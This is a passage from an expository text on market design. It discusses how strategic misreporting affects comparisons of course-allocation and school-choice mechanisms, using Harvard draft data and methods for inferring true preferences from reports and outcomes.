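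The error is smaller for the average rank of a student's ten courses. The draft's advantage is 1.08 places with truthful reports and 0.75 with actual ones, a fall of about 31 percent. In their 2010 working paper, Budish and Cantillon reported that it fell by half. The appendix to the published article has several other versions of this comparison, which differ in how the researchers reconstructed students' true preferences.

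| Version of the data | Lead on favourite courses, truthful draft | Lead on favourite courses, actual draft | Advantage in average rank, truthful draft | Advantage in average rank, actual draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published main version | 33.2 points | 14.3 points | 1.08 | 0.75 |
| 2010 working paper | 36 points | 13 points | 1.18 | 0.59 |
| Rankings from the May trial run instead of July | 35.5 points | 12.6 points | 1.04 | 0.59 |
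| All discrepancies are changes of mind | 32.5 points | 15.7 points | 1.02 | 0.83 |
| All discrepancies are strategic mistakes | 35.4 points | 12.4 points | 2.19 | 1.70 |

The rank figures in the last row are large because the dictatorship's average rank there is 9.95, compared with 8.59 to 8.94 in the other versions. The 9.95 may be a misprint for 8.95, which would make the two advantages 1.19 and 0.70.

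The May trial run took place only ten days after the survey, so students had little time to change their minds, but they may have been using it to learn how to play. The draft's lead on favourite courses is nearly the same in May as in July. Whatever the treatment, assuming truthful play makes this lead two to three times too large.

In all these versions the draft still beats the dictatorship. But the order changes when the alternative is closer to the draft, as with the proxy draft, in which a computer plays strategically for each student. If everyone reports truthfully to both, 56 percent of risk-neutral students who care about average rank prefer the ordinary draft and 43 percent prefer the proxy draft. With students' actual reports to the ordinary draft, 39 percent prefer the ordinary draft and 60 percent prefer the proxy draft. A researcher who assumed truthful reports would have advised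 Harvard to keep the draft. Budish's comparison of the draft with A-CEEI reverses in the same way.

The preference model can matter as much as the reports, and adding strategic behaviour to made-up preferences doesn't make the preferences realistic. In the artificial economy that Budish and Cantillon built without survey data, the dictatorship gave only 29.8 percent of students their favourite course. The draft's lead was 69.3 points with truthful reports and 56.7 with exaggerated ones. Exaggeration reduced the lead by 12.6 points, compared with 18.9 in the published Harvard data, but even the reduced lead was much larger than either Harvard lead.

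### Inferring preferences from strategic reports

Often the only data are reports to a manipulable mechanism. Che and colleagues call inferring true preferences from these reports a central challenge for empirical work on school choice. In one approach, researchers treat each possible report as a lottery and infer which preferences would lead a student to choose the one she did.

The researcher first estimates the chances that each report offers. She can draw classmates' reports at random from the real ones, run the mechanism, and repeat this many times to see how often each report wins each place. If report $R$ gives a student a probability $p_j(R)$ of place $j$, which she values at $v_j$, and she chose the best report available, then

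$$\sum_j p_j(R)\,v_j \;\ge\; \sum_j p_j(R')\,v_j \quad \text{for every other report } R'.$$

Each observed report thus rules out some values. In the earlier example of immediate acceptance, a student who ranked school A first had a 56 percent chance of a seat there, and one who ranked B first had an 83 percent chance of a seat at B. Both got C, worth nothing to them, if they missed. A family that ranks B first has shown only that

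$$0.83\,v_B \;\ge\; 0.56\,v_A,$$

so it values B at least two thirds as much as A. If a researcher took the ranking literally, she would conclude that the family prefers B.

One report isn't enough to determine a family's values, but changes in the admission chances help. Suppose the chances next year are 60 percent at A and 75 percent at B. A family then ranks B first only if it values B at least 0.8 times as much as A. If the share of families ranking B first falls from 30 to 22 percent and tastes haven't changed, then about 8 percent of families value B between two thirds and 0.8 times as much as A. Something that affects how much a family likes a school but not its chances of admission also helps, such as distance when schools give nearby families no priority. The researcher then chooses the model of tastes that best explains all the reports.

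Correcting for strategic ranking can make a large difference. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, 83 percent of students got the school they had ranked first, but corrected estimates suggest that only 72 percent got their true favourite. The estimates also imply that the average student is slightly better off under immediate acceptance than under deferred acceptance, if families play optimally.

That condition is demanding because families have to know their chances of admission. In New Haven, Connecticut, families' beliefs about those chances were often wrong. Given the errors researchers observed, switching to deferred acceptance with truthful reports would make families better off. Assuming accurate beliefs would have led the researchers to the opposite conclusion. When possible, it is better to ask families what they think their chances are than to calculate the chances for them.

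The same approach works for course allocation, though some reports reveal very little. In the Harvard draft, a student who ranks a crowded course above an uncrowded one may be doing so only because the crowded course will fill sooner. A student who ranks the uncrowded course higher has no strategic reason to use an early turn on it, so her ranking is better evidence of her tastes. Researchers can use this difference, but they still can't tell which of several crowded courses a student liked best without modelling which courses she expected to fill.

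### Inferring preferences from outcomes

Another method ignores most of the report and uses the student's final assignment. Fack, Grenet and He (2019), in *Beyond Truth-Telling*, argue that assuming truthful rankings can be too restrictive even when the mechanism is strategy-proof. They propose assuming only that the outcome is stable. When schools rank students strictly by something students know in advance, such as a test score, stability means that each student attends her favourite school among those she qualifies for.

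Suppose a student has a score of 70, and the lowest scores admitted are 80 at school X, 65 at Y and 50 at Z. She lists only Y and Z, and gets Y. A researcher who assumes truthful rankings concludes that the student likes X least or wouldn't attend it. But the student may have left X out because she knew she couldn't get in. A researcher who assumes stability concludes only that the student prefers Y to Z, since those were the schools open to her.

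The data then become a set of ordinary choices from different menus. In a common statistical model, the probability that student $i$ attends school $s$ from her menu $M_i$ is

$$\frac{e^{V_{is}}}{\sum_{j \in M_i} e^{V_{ij}}},$$

where $V_{is}$ is the part of her utility that the researcher can explain, for example by distance and school quality. If the explained utilities are 1.0 for Y and 0.3 for Z, the model predicts that she attends Y with a probability of 67 percent. The researcher adjusts the weights on distance and quality until the predictions fit the whole population as well as possible.

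With this method, a researcher learns nothing about X from this student's choice, and a school that admits only top scorers provides evidence only about top scorers' tastes. The method also fails if a student was wrong about which schools were out of reach. If she had mistakenly left out Y as well, she would have gone to Z, and the researcher would have wrongly inferred that she prefers Z to Y. A researcher would make the same mistake about the Hungarian applicants who lost tuition waivers by not asking for them. When a lottery breaks ties after students submit their lists, students can't know in advance which schools are out of reach, so the assumption is less plausible.

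Live course registration suits this method because students see which courses are open when they choose. If the registrar logs the time of each enrolment, a researcher can reconstruct every student's menu. The menus contain schedules instead of single courses, and a student choosing five of 20 open courses has 15,504 possible schedules. A researcher therefore needs a simplification such as the additive utilities in Kornbluth and Kushnir's model.

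Che and colleagues also describe weaker approaches, which require only that students avoid plainly bad reports, and ways to choose among the assumptions. If assuming truthful rankings and assuming stability lead to nearly the same estimates, the researcher can use the rankings, which contain more information. If the estimates differ, students probably left out or reordered schools for reasons other than taste.

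### Checking the assumption

After choosing defensible preferences for her simulated students, a researcher still has to decide what they report. The following checks are ordered from least to most work, and the later ones are unnecessary for some mechanisms.

The first step is to classify each mechanism in the comparison as the code implements it. Kornbluth and Kushnir did this in principle when they justified truthful reports by the properties of their mechanisms. Implementation details can matter, as the different versions of A-CEEI show. Kornbluth and Kushnir's pseudo-market spreads student budgets evenly over a range of 25 percent, while the largest lottery bonus for Wharton's second-years was about 1.6 percent of the base budget. Both designs can be strategy-proof in the large, but a result about how much students can gain by misreporting in one may not apply to the other. The classification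 also depends on students' preferences, since truthful reporting under Yankee Swap is safe for students who value all approved courses equally but not for Ann.

If a mechanism is strategy-proof, no student can gain by lying. If it is only strategy-proof in the large, the researcher should search for profitable lies in a market of the size being simulated, as Budish and colleagues did with reports from three business schools. A smaller search may be enough for many studies. The researcher picks some of the simulated students and tests the lies that theory suggests, such as claiming interest in a cheap course or understating the value of a free one. She should use the same lottery draws for the truthful and the false report, so that luck doesn't hide a small gain. Like Budish and colleagues, she should also retest apparent gains on new draws and try the search on a draft mechanism.

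When students can gain by misreporting, a simulation needs a substitute for truthful reports. The most demanding substitute is a best response, in which students choose the best report given their chances of getting each course, and the simulation repeats until those chances stop changing. Budish and Cantillon used this kind of loop to compute their proxy draft. The simplest substitute is a rule of thumb, such as having students exaggerate courses' common appeal, as in Budish and Cantillon's artificial economy. A rule of thumb is crude, but it is easy to vary and doesn't require students to know everything about one another.

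Real populations include both truthful and strategic students. *Gaming the Boston School Choice Mechanism in Beijing* cites evidence that parents differ in how much they strategize. This is consistent with Pathak and Sönmez's model, in which some families are honest and others are strategic. A simulation can vary the share of strategic students from none to all.

The earlier example of the draft with three equal groups shows why this is useful. Only group B gains from misreporting, by putting course 1 first. If a share $q$ of group B does so, everyone who asks for course 1 in the first round gets it with probability

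$$\frac{2}{2+q}.$$

| Share of group B that misreports | Groups A and C get their best schedule | Group B's strategic students get it | Group B's truthful students get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | – | 0% |
| Half | 80% | 80% | 0% |
| All | 67% | 67% | – |

In every row, two thirds of all students get their best schedule. A researcher who reported only this average would conclude that strategic behaviour doesn't matter, although it determines which students get their best schedule.

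The next check is to add mistakes to the simulated reports, as Soumalias and colleagues did. This check applies to strategy-proof mechanisms as well. The errors should fit what each mechanism requires of students, because a student choosing from open courses makes different errors from one who scores 50 courses in advance. Budish and Kessler's students contradicted their scores in about 16 percent of comparisons between schedules, and a researcher simulating a scoring mechanism can use that rate as a target. Suppose that errors in the scores make the reported difference between two schedules normally distributed around the true difference, with standard deviation $s$. A student then contradicts her scores 31 percent of the time if the true difference is half of $s$, 16 percent if it equals $s$, and 2 percent if it is twice $s$. The researcher can adjust $s$ until the contradiction rate over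 a realistic set of pairs of schedules matches the target.

She should add these errors only to true preferences, because real reports already contain mistakes and adding more would count them twice. Errors also aren't spread evenly across students. Hassidim and colleagues found that weaker applicants in the Israeli psychology match were more likely to misreport, so a simulation that gives everyone the same error rate would misjudge which students the errors hurt.

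Finally, the researcher compares the mechanisms again under each set of assumptions and checks whether their ranking changes. Budish and Cantillon did this with every version of their data, and in all of them a planner who adds up the utilities of risk-neutral students would prefer the truthful draft to the actual one, and the actual draft to the dictatorship. The researcher can also work out how wrong the assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. At Harvard, strategic reports lowered the draft's result on favourite courses by 18.9 points, and it could have fallen another 14.3 before the dictatorship matched it.
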